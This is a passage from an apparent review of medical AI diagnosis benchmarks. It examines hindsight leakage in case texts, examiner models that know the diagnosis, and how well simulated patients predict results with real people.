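The difference between the summary and the arrival-time record is an upper bound on hindsight, because a doctor could have learned some of the summary's extra facts at the bedside. MIMIC-IV contains no notes that emergency doctors wrote while seeing the patient, so the arrival-time record lacks the story of the current illness, which is most of what a patient tells a doctor. This probably explains why the record was barely more useful than the patient's sex and chief complaint.

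Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an invented 68-year-old woman. Her record from arrival lists "weakness", a fast pulse and low blood pressure. The summary includes two days of black, tarry stools and daily ibuprofen for her knee, which points to bleeding in the gut. The text alone doesn't show whether she reported these details on arrival or someone picked them out later because they explained the bleeding.

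The gains varied widely by disease. Averaged over the four models, the summary raised accuracy by 48 points for intestinal obstruction, 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery and 27 for bleeding in the gut. It slightly lowered accuracy for headache and for nausea and vomiting, because the complaint is itself the diagnosis. The largest gains tended to be for diseases that doctors confirm with a scan or procedure. Hindsight would produce this pattern, but a good history would also help most when the chief complaint is vague.

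The distinction matters even more for a simulated patient. Its file should contain the black stools, so that the doctor agent can learn about them by asking. But if the file contains little else, the test is unfair, because almost any sensible question leads towards the answer. HINDAUDIT didn't include a conversational patient, so it can't show how much easier this makes a consultation. Researchers could measure this by building two simulated patients from each admission, one from the emergency doctor's first note and one from the discharge summary, and comparing how often the same doctor agents diagnose each correctly.

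### Why removing the disease name does not help

Deleting diagnosis words made every description harder but barely changed the gaps, which remained at 14.8 and 20.3 points. DiagGym's check had already removed the most obvious cases, rejecting 34.6% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 46.9% of those that passed still contained a diagnosis word.

To see which words gave the diagnosis away, Zhu and colleagues trained a simple classifier that weighs individual words and short phrases. It relied on words such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" for intestinal obstruction. Its strongest words included "pleuritic" and "clots" for pulmonary embolism, and "calf" for a clot in a vein. The traveller's record could contain several of these words even if a search for the name of her disease found nothing.

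They then deleted all words about diagnoses, tests, treatments, events in hospital and medical history from the summaries. From the symptoms that remained, the classifier still chose the right group 49.9% of the time, compared with 35.8% from the chief complaint alone.

Recent benchmarks still concentrate on removing the name of the diagnosis. *VeriDx* (2026) uses a model to check whether the opening presentation directly states the confirmed diagnosis, and deletes the phrase if it does. The more thorough *MMRareBench* (2026) removes titles, abstracts and conclusions, hides figure captions in some tasks, and replaces the disease name and its synonyms with a placeholder. Automatic checks then reject about 30% of the candidate questions. These precautions are worth taking because they stop a model from copying the answer, but neither benchmark's method would remove a clinical term such as "melena".

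Replacing diagnosis words with placeholders can even add a clue. In HINDAUDIT, it raised the word classifier's accuracy from 49.1% to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders showed how often the record had named the disease. Deleting the words avoided this. Placeholders hardly affected the language models that Zhu and colleagues checked, so the problem matters mainly to researchers who use simple classifiers to look for leaks.

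*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) describes a similar limit in systems that use clinical notes to predict events such as discharge. Removing words that name the outcome still leaves indirect signs of it, because staff often write about what they expect to do before they formally do it.

### Agents that can order tests

Zhu and colleagues found that letting doctor agents order tests did not fully make up for a sparse opening description. They gave six agents the same 1,053 cases and let each request blood and urine tests, the first scan or the admission examination up to eight times, returning the real recorded results. The agents averaged 30.7% with the arrival-time record, 37.9% with the summary and 43.2% with the discharge history, so the two retrospective texts raised the average by 7.2 and 12.5 points.

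The six agents ranked in nearly the same order whether they read the summary or the arrival-time record. The rank correlation was 0.87, and only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed places. But scores on the arrival-time record ranged from 22.5% to 38.7%, so most agents were far enough apart to keep their places. The result is weaker evidence that rankings would hold in a benchmark comparing several leading models of similar ability.

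The six agents included the four models that had earlier diagnosed the cases without tests. With the arrival-time record, those four models averaged 25.4% without tests and 30.8% when they could order them. With the summary, they averaged 39.7% without tests and 38.3% when they could order them. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different instructions, but it suggests that the summary already contained much of what the tests could add. A benchmark that opens with such a summary may be a poor measure of how well a model chooses which tests to order.

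### Whether an informed examiner leaks

For the examiner, Zhu and colleagues focused on laboratory results. They gave simulators one of three profiles: the retrospective history with the diagnosis, the same history without it, or only the patient's sex and chief complaint. A separate statistical model, the judge, then predicted the diagnosis from the simulated results. They had trained it only on real results, so it could not learn patterns specific to any simulator. If an examiner leaked the diagnosis, its results should have pointed to the disease more strongly than real ones did.

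Before each test, they recorded what they expected, how they would measure it and what would count as success. The table lists all the registered tests in the order they ran them. "Probability" means the average probability the judge or classifier assigned to the correct diagnosis.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference in points | Rule met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trained examiner with diagnosis, against real results | Accuracy | −8.0 | No |
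| Prompted 14B examiner with diagnosis, against the same without it | Accuracy | +0.7 | No |
| Prompted 14B examiner with full profile, against real results | Probability | −14.3 | No |
| The same examiner, against one given only sex and complaint | Probability | +1.7 | No, because the rule required both this and the previous comparison to be positive |
| Benchmark summary, against chief complaint | Probability | +0.2 | No |
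| Doctor agent's score with full-profile examiner, against one given only sex and complaint | Accuracy | 0.0 | No |
| Prompted 32B examiner with full profile, against real results | Probability | −11.7 | No |
| Replication: summary and discharge history, against arrival-time record | Accuracy | +11.1 and +18.1 | Yes |

Naming the diagnosis had very little effect. The largest increase in accuracy was 1.35 points, for the small trained examiner, and the prompted examiners showed no measurable change. The simulated results did not reveal more than the real ones in any of these tests.

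One of the failed tests, which compared summaries with chief complaints, is misleading. The classifier's accuracy rose from 35.7% with chief complaints to 49.1% with summaries, but it was less confident with the summaries, so its average probability barely changed. Zhu and colleagues kept to their rule and reported the test as failed, which makes the rest of their record easier to trust. However, the registration was internal, and they designed each test after seeing the result of the previous one.

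The finding that naming the diagnosis hardly matters has a more serious problem. A word classifier identified the diagnosis from the retrospective history in 55.9% of cases, compared with 40.0% for a classifier reading all the real examination results. Naming the diagnosis therefore adds little for an examiner that already has this history. HINDAUDIT didn't test an examiner given the diagnosis and only the facts known on arrival, for which the diagnosis might matter much more.

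Giving examiners both the history and the diagnosis raised the judge's probability for the correct disease slightly, by 1.4 to 5.9 points, compared with giving them only the patient's sex and complaint. Most of this increase must come from the history, since adding the diagnosis to it changed so little.

### Signal retention

Simulated results can be uninformative as well as too revealing. Zhu and colleagues measure this with signal retention, the share of the diagnostic information in real results that survives in simulated ones:

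signal retention = (simulated − chance) / (real − chance)

"Simulated" and "real" are the average probabilities the judge gives to the correct diagnosis when given simulated and real test results. With 50 possible diagnoses, chance is 1/50, or 0.02. A value of 1 means the simulated results are as informative as real ones, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. A value above 1 would suggest leakage.

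Eight of the 50 groups, including urinary infection and acute kidney failure, are ones that doctors usually diagnose from blood and urine tests. For these, the judge gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.264 from real results and 0.110 from those of a prompted examiner:

(0.110 − 0.02) / (0.264 − 0.02) = 0.090 / 0.244 ≈ 0.37

The examiner kept about 37% of the signal. Dividing 0.110 by 0.264 would give 42%, which is too high because it includes what the judge could have achieved by guessing.

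The next table shows retention across all 50 groups for examiners that had the history and the diagnosis. The simple judge uses only the values, while the flexible judge can detect more complex patterns and is also given whether the report marks a result as abnormal.

| Examiner | Type | Simple judge | Flexible judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Prompted | 16% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | Prompted | 20% | 49% |
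| Qwen2.5-72B | Prompted | 27% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Prompted | 32% | 58% |
| DiagGym | Trained | 72% | 76% |

DiagGym kept much more of the signal than any prompted examiner, whichever judge scored the results. This is consistent with physicians finding its results more coherent. It kept a similar share (70% with the simple judge) on cases held out from its training, so memorised records probably don't explain its advantage. Prompted examiners with 72 billion parameters did not clearly perform better than those with 32 billion.

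All these examiners are open-weight models that Zhu and colleagues could run on their own server, which kept the patient records private. They did not test o4-mini, which SDBench uses as its gatekeeper. A stronger model might lose less of the signal. They also audited only laboratory panels. An examiner given the diagnosis has more ways to hint at it in a written scan or pathology report, because it generates the wording as well as the numbers.

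### When an informed examiner raised scores

The registered test with a doctor agent provides little evidence about leakage. The agent hardly used the laboratory results, scoring 20.7% with real results and 19.6% with none, so leakage from the examiner had little chance to inflate its score.

Zhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the eight groups that depend on blood and urine tests, using a 32-billion-parameter agent that did benefit from the results. On these 175 cases, the agent was right 4.0 percentage points (seven cases) more often when the examiner had the history and diagnosis than when the examiner had only the patient's sex and complaint. The agent also included the correct diagnosis in its first five choices 8.0 points more often with the better-informed examiner's results than with real results. Its first choice was right 1.7 points more often, but that difference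 could easily be chance.

Results carrying 37% of the real signal helped an agent more than the real results did, and Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the examiner makes patients too typical. For example, if a man with a urinary infection had a normal white cell count, an examiner given the diagnosis may report the raised count typical of an infection. The 32-billion-parameter examiner changed 61% of such unexpectedly normal results to the typical abnormal ones when it had the full profile, and 39% when it had only the sex and complaint. The agent may use only a few textbook values, while the judge's assessment covers 300 kinds of result and so also reflects the information lost from the rest.

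This explanation is plausible but not yet established. Zhu and colleagues chose the subset after the main test had failed, made many comparisons without correcting for them, and changed the history and the diagnosis together. In a fair repeat, researchers would choose the diseases in advance, check that the agents use the results, and change only the line that names the diagnosis.

### Rare diseases

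Treatments can reveal a diagnosis too, especially when a disease is rare and its treatment unusual. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit of rare-disease diagnosis by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), which showed that language models infer the disease from treatments mentioned in the retrospective narrative. For example, a child on a low-phenylalanine diet almost certainly has phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body can't break down the amino acid phenylalanine. Doctors prescribe the diet because they have diagnosed the disorder, so it shouldn't appear in a case used to test diagnosis.

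Another problem is that the same published case report can supply both the test case and the reference material. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, studied programs that compare a patient's symptoms with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public catalogue of the signs of each disease. Its curators add symptoms from published reports, sometimes including the report that describes the test patient.

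They followed 991 patients from 154 publications through successive releases of the catalogue. Each patient scored 1 if the program ranked the correct disease first, 1/2 if it ranked it second, and so on. The average was 0.26 in the last release before the catalogue cited the patient's report and 0.84 in the first release that cited it. Removing everything that cited the report from the later release lowered the average to 0.05.

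That last figure somewhat overstates the dependence, because the removal also deleted symptoms that other publications supported, and the catalogue had meanwhile gained information about competing diseases. But adding unrelated papers raised the score by only 0.002, so the catalogue's general growth can't explain the jump. Ahmed and colleagues did not test language models or consultations, but a doctor agent that can search the literature could still find its own patient's case there. Nori and colleagues barred their physicians from using search engines for this reason.

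### Cases without hindsight

The most direct remedy is to build cases from text written before anyone knew the diagnosis. Where this isn't possible, Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing an arrival-time score beside every benchmark score to show how much the case text contributes.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) shows how researchers can use later information to set the reference answer without giving it to the model. For real emergency patients, it captured what was known at triage, during the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission to a ward. Two physicians then read the whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis.

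In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replay hospital admissions step by step. They release each finding on the day it became known, or on the latest plausible day if the date is uncertain, so a mistake is more likely to withhold evidence than to leak it. They also hide the clinicians' opinions and plans. However, some of the evidence still comes from an account of the hospital stay written afterwards, so the replay can correct when a fact appears but not the author's reasons for including it. The replay also has no results for tests that nobody ordered, a gap that SDBench and DiagGym tried to fill.

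A record that contains no later information can still reflect a clinician's judgement. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends freezing the record at the moment the model must answer, but notes that it may already include an unplanned test or a specialist consultation, either of which suggests that a clinician was worried. A model that relies on these signs may be useful in a hospital, but its success doesn't show that it would have recognised the problem before a clinician did.

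A simulated patient also needs more material than a triage record provides. "Chest pain" and a pulse rate aren't enough to answer 20 turns of questions, and a patient model that filled the gaps itself would again be inventing symptoms. The best source would be a recording or full note of the first interview, made before the test results came back, because it would include details that later proved irrelevant as well as those that pointed to the diagnosis.

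Designers can avoid retrospective notes by generating cases from disease knowledge, as ClinDEF does, though Tang and colleagues themselves regard real cases as the gold standard. But generated cases tend to be typical of their disease, and unless designers add unrelated complaints, they will contain no misleading details. The traveller's case, for example, would include her flight and sore calf but not her suitcase.

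## Comparing simulated patients with real people

A simulated patient can keep to its file, sound natural and hide the diagnosis, yet still respond to a doctor agent differently from a person who is ill. To check for this difference, researchers have to test the same doctor agents with people and compare the results. If scores with the simulated patient predict scores with people, the simulation has predictive validity.

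How well simulated patients must predict results with real people depends on the purpose. To choose the better of two doctor agents, a researcher only needs the one that does better with simulated patients to also do better with real ones. Predicting how often an agent will be right in a clinic requires its scores with simulated patients to match its scores with real ones. Finding failures requires some simulated patients that act as real ones might, even if most don't. For training, the simulator is good enough if the trained model then does better with real people.

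### A trial with 1,298 people

The closest thing to a direct test is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Oxford. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them medical scenarios to deal with as if they were at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a pulmonary embolism, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions they would consider. Each scenario contained irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which facts to mention.

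Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

When the models read the full scenario and answered alone, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing a level of care, and worse at naming conditions.

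In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and only seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later. People also failed to use much of the information they received. The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users named one in their final answers. But only a third of the models' suggestions were correct, and people could barely tell which.

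A benchmark such as AgentClinic ends when the doctor agent names a disease, so it can't detect this second loss.

### The same trial with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They adapted the patient prompt from CRAFT-MD, which tells the simulated patient that it has no medical knowledge and must not invent symptoms. The simulated patient consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario, for a total of 300 conversations, and gave the final answers itself.

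| Who answered | Right level of care | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| People using the models | Less than 44.2% | Less than 34.5% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 57.3% | 60.7% |

The simulated patients chose the right level of care about as often as the models did alone, so the simulation did not reproduce the trouble that real people had with this task. In naming conditions, the simulated patients scored 34 percentage points lower than the models alone, a little over half the drop for real people.

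Their results also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated patient chose the right level of care either in all ten runs or in none. If each run had an independent 57% chance of success, all ten results would match in only about one of every 250 sets of ten runs. Running the same simulated patient ten times therefore added little to running it once.

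To test whether the simulation predicted which scenarios people would find hard, the researchers fitted a straight line across the ten scenarios for each model:

people's accuracy = a + b × simulated patients' accuracy

The slope, b, is the regression coefficient. If b were 1, people would score ten points higher, on average, on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. If b were 0, the simulated score would not help predict the human one.

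| Model giving advice | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulation had no predictive value for conditions. It reproduced part of the overall drop but not where it occurred. The slopes for level of care are positive, but only GPT-4o's is clearly above zero.

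Since nearly all the simulated scores for level of care were 0 or 100%, a slope of 0.33 means that people scored roughly 33 percentage points higher in the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than in those they always got wrong. For example, people might have scored 60% in the first group and 27% in the second. The simulated scores would then have been lower for the harder scenarios, as they should be, but would have greatly exaggerated the difference.

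A low slope can therefore go with a fairly high correlation, which measures how consistently two scores rise and fall together. If the margins in the table are ordinary 95% intervals from ten scenarios, the correlation follows from the slope:

r = t / √(t² + 8)

where t is the slope divided by its standard error. For GPT-4o, the standard error is about 0.108, so t is about 3.0 and r about 0.73. The same calculation gives 0.63 for Llama 3 and 0.39 for Command R+. Bean and colleagues call the simulated scores "only weakly predictive", which is fair as a description of their size but perhaps too harsh about the order of the scenarios. With only ten scenarios, all three correlations are very uncertain.

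The lines compare scenarios, so they don't show whether simulated patients would rank the three models correctly. The human results offer little basis for checking such a ranking, because people did about equally badly with all three models. The study also used one patient prompt with no personas, and varied personas might have produced less uniform results. The human participants read about symptoms they didn't have, and real patients may describe their own illness better, or worse if they are frightened.

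### How simulated patients behave differently

One likely cause of the mismatch is that most simulated patients run on models trained to be helpful assistants. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argue that this training makes them too cooperative. They used about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to train a small model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side. GPT-4o completed 74.6% of coding and maths tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They also found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, so the strongest available model may be a poor choice to play a patient.

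The lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, because a small model could make the task harder by garbling the request. Training on real conversations doesn't remove every difference between simulated and real users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which compares simulated customers with real ones, UserLM-8b gave 4.8 identifier-like details per turn, compared with 2.6 for people. An assistant that receives such details unprompted has less need to ask for them.

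Simulated users can also match people on obvious measures but differ on others. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), conversations with simulated and human users had similar numbers of turns and words. But simulated users were polite in 39.2% of their turns and asked questions in 18.8%, about twice the human rates of 19.9% and 9.8%. Telling the simulated users to be less polite helped only partly.

These three studies are not about medicine. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) studied health chatbots in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*. They analysed 2,053 real conversations and found that patients' communication and emotions varied widely. They built a simulator that models the clinical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and style separately. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. If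 half the conversations were simulated, recognising one in ten and guessing the rest would give the same score.

This is a much better comparison than KlinikeBench's, which used invented conversations as its reference. But people who can't tell two transcripts apart may be judging the style, while a chatbot's answer also depends on which facts the patient gives and when. Matos and colleagues tested how well four language models judged urgency, using five personas and 1,164 cases, and found that the way the patient communicated could significantly change the result.

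A simulated patient may also be convincing on its own but too similar to the others. *The Average Patient* (2026) examines this in psychiatry by having 17 models fill in questionnaires as patients. The main questionnaire, the PHQ-9, covers nine symptoms of depression, each scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The paper compares the models' answers with those of 41,714 American adults, matching simulated and real respondents by total score.

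The measure of variety is the sum of the differences between two respondents' answers to each question, averaged over pairs with the same total score. For example, if one person scores 2 on all nine questions and another scores 3 on six and 0 on three, both have a total of 18, but their answers differ by 1 on six questions and by 2 on three, which adds up to 12. Across several questionnaires and groups of people, real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated patients with the same totals.

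Simulated patients tended to report every symptom to some degree. At PHQ-9 totals of 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" to 10 to 15% of the questions, while the models did so for at most 4.5%. The models also overstated the severity of the depression they were assigned. Those assigned mild depression had a median total of 12, which is in the moderate range.

In the simulated interviews in *The Average Patient*, patients given only a level of severity had nearly every symptom, so an assessment agent that reported every symptom as present would have seemed as accurate as one that used the patients' answers. With patients based on real people's answers, reporting every symptom as present would have been correct for 81% of symptoms, while the agent tested was correct for 96 to 98%.

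The same patients made the agent look worse at judging severity than it was. The agent placed 20 to 26% of them in the severity range they had been told to portray, compared with 42 to 61% of patients based on real answers. The lower rate was mostly due to patients who exaggerated.

Using real answers as the patient's background restored half to two thirds of the missing variety. The problem is probably smaller for simulated patients with detailed case files, because the files list which symptoms they lack. It should be worst when designers generate patients from the name of a disease, since such cases already tend to be typical.

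### Actors and their scripts

Other studies use human actors in place of real patients. In *Human or LLM as Standardized Patients?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared human standardized patients with EasyMED, a simulated patient for medical students. They took doctors' questions from existing dialogues, had EasyMED answer them, and used GPT-4o to grade both sets of answers on eight criteria, including consistency with the case and not volunteering information. EasyMED scored 96.98 out of 100, and the humans scored 97.33.

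But the human answers came from two manuals for training standardized patients. Dialogues in a manual show how the role should be played, so one would expect a nearly perfect score. The result shows that EasyMED follows the rules of the role about as well as the manuals' examples do. In the ACL conference version of their paper, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that EasyMED matched human standardized patients more closely than earlier simulators did, particularly in consistency and disclosure.

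Zhang and colleagues also had 14 students practise with EasyMED and with human standardized patients for two weeks each, in one order or the other. In the first two weeks, test scores rose by 15.5 points with EasyMED and 12.2 with humans. The 3.3-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the trial is too small to show that the two methods are equally good or that either is better.

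*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of actors playing patients with breathing problems, and gave ten models the same 1,095 questions and remarks from the doctor. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to that, but several models used about three times as many words, and Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. All ten models used fewer fillers such as "um" than the actors did, and their replies stayed closer to the question in meaning. This last difference matters most for diagnosis, because a patient who always sticks to the question is easier to interview.

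People pretending to be ill can still vary more than the models do. *The Average Patient* uses data from a study in which 39 uninjured students faked the after-effects of an injury to get their fees reduced. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as students who really had been injured. No model playing an injured student exceeded 37%. The study was small and used only one questionnaire, but it suggests that people draw on some knowledge of how illness varies even when they are faking.

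Actors in a clinical examination have less freedom because they work from a script. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a video version of AMIE with 15 professional actors and 100 written scenarios. Each scenario came with a correct diagnosis, plausible alternatives and a marking scheme. The researchers had to distinguish signs that an actor can perform from those that can't be faked. An actor brings a human voice, face and sense of timing, but the symptoms come from a case file, as they do for a simulated patient. If the case is too typical or was written with hindsight, the actor will reproduce those faults too. Agreement between simulated patients and actors is therefore only partial evidence that either would predict results with real patients.

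Actors also can't test everything that matters in care. In a real-world study of AMIE, primary care physicians' management plans were more practical and more cost-effective than AMIE's, according to an abstract reproduced by OpenTrain, a website that indexes research papers. Practicality and cost depend on the clinic and the patient's circumstances, which a script may barely mention.

### Training in simulation

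The evidence is more favourable when simulated patients are used to train a model. After AMIE had been trained with simulated patients, Tu and colleagues compared it with 20 primary care physicians in 159 scenarios played by actors over text chat. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. However, AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate when based on the physicians' conversations as when based on its own, so its advantage came from interpreting information rather than collecting it. The comparison also doesn't show how much the training with simulated patients contributed.

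In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to conduct a first psychiatric interview, rewarding it for simulated consultations that another model graded highly. To isolate the effect of this training, they compared the trained model with the untrained version, using the same prompt. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios, and each version conducted one interview per scenario. Another 15 psychiatrists graded the transcripts without knowing which version they were reading.

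The trained model scored higher in 46 of the 60 scenarios. Its list of possible diagnoses was appropriate 68.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model. This is good evidence that skills learned from simulated patients can carry over to conversations with people. But the trained model was far from good enough to work alone, since it recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of its consultations.

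The psychiatrists may have been easier to interview than real patients. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that psychiatrists may present symptoms in a textbook pattern. The psychiatrists also decided at each turn whether the model had done enough to be told the next important fact, and the simulated patients in training had withheld facts in much the same way.

The same 60 scenarios also show how well a simulated test would have predicted the result. Schmidgall and colleagues ran them again with simulated patients and with a language model as the grader. They measured the benefit of training by the standardized gain:

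d = average gain / standard deviation of the gains

The gain is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's score in the same scenario.

| Patient | Grader | Standardized gain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists | Psychiatrists | 0.71 |
| Psychiatrists | Language model | 1.48 |
| Language model | Language model | 2.11 |

The fully simulated test correctly found that training helped, but it exaggerated the standardized gain by a factor of three. Much of the exaggeration came from the grader, since the gain doubled when a language model graded the same transcripts. Replacing the psychiatrists with simulated patients then raised the standardized gain again, and increased the average gain on the language model's 0-to-1 scale from 0.21 to 0.34.

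The trained model's interviews also took a median of 16 turns with simulated patients and 60 with real people, while the untrained model's took 8 with either. The trained model had learned on this simulator, so it may have learned to get information from it quickly. A difference in the chat interface may also have contributed. A simulator is likely to overstate the performance of any model trained on it, so a fair comparison would use a different simulator.

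The simulation was poor at identifying the scenarios in which training helped most. The correlation between the gains in the simulated test and those in the psychiatrists' test was 0.09. Noise must be part of the reason, because only one psychiatrist graded each transcript. But when the language model and the psychiatrists graded the same transcripts, the gains they measured had a correlation of 0.40, so noise in the psychiatrists' grades can't be the whole explanation.

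Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can rank models but can't measure how much their performance differs. That limitation is well supported, but the claim about ranking rests on a single pair of models, one of which had trained in the simulator. The difference between the two was large, so the claim may not hold for models that perform more similarly.

### Finding failures and forecasting results in care

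Simulated patients are most clearly useful for finding failures in situations too dangerous to test with real patients. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 256 difficult cases, including patients who hide a crisis behind a harmless complaint. The trained model failed to send the patient for urgent help in 12.9% of them, compared with 30.5% for the untrained one. These percentages aren't estimates of how often either model would fail in a clinic, because the researchers designed the cases to cause failures. But a clinician can read each failed conversation and judge whether a real patient might have said the same things. If so, the model has a weakness that needs fixing, even if such patients are rare.

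A test with simulated patients that finds no failures is much less informative than one that does. In the Oxford study, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test could easily miss such a failure if the simulated patient phrases its symptoms in nearly the same way on every run. To look for it, researchers would have to vary the wording while keeping the facts the same.

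Predicting how a model will perform in care is the hardest use of simulated patients to justify, because it requires results from people with real illnesses. *SymptomAI* (2026) shows that researchers can collect such results on a large scale. The study randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom-checking agent. Of these, 1,228 later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and a panel of clinicians reviewed 517 of their cases. Versions that interviewed users about their symptoms before suggesting a diagnosis did substantially better than those that let the user lead. This fits the Oxford finding that people often leave out important facts at first.

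Researchers could test predictive validity by building a simulated patient from each of these cases and giving it to the same five agents. They could then fit a line like Bean and colleagues did, but across agents instead of scenarios, to see whether the simulated scores rank the agents correctly and how much they overstate accuracy. Five agents would be too few to fit the line precisely, and the diagnoses depend on what users chose to report. The case files would also need more than the original conversations, because each person told the agent only part of their story, and a different agent might have asked about the rest.
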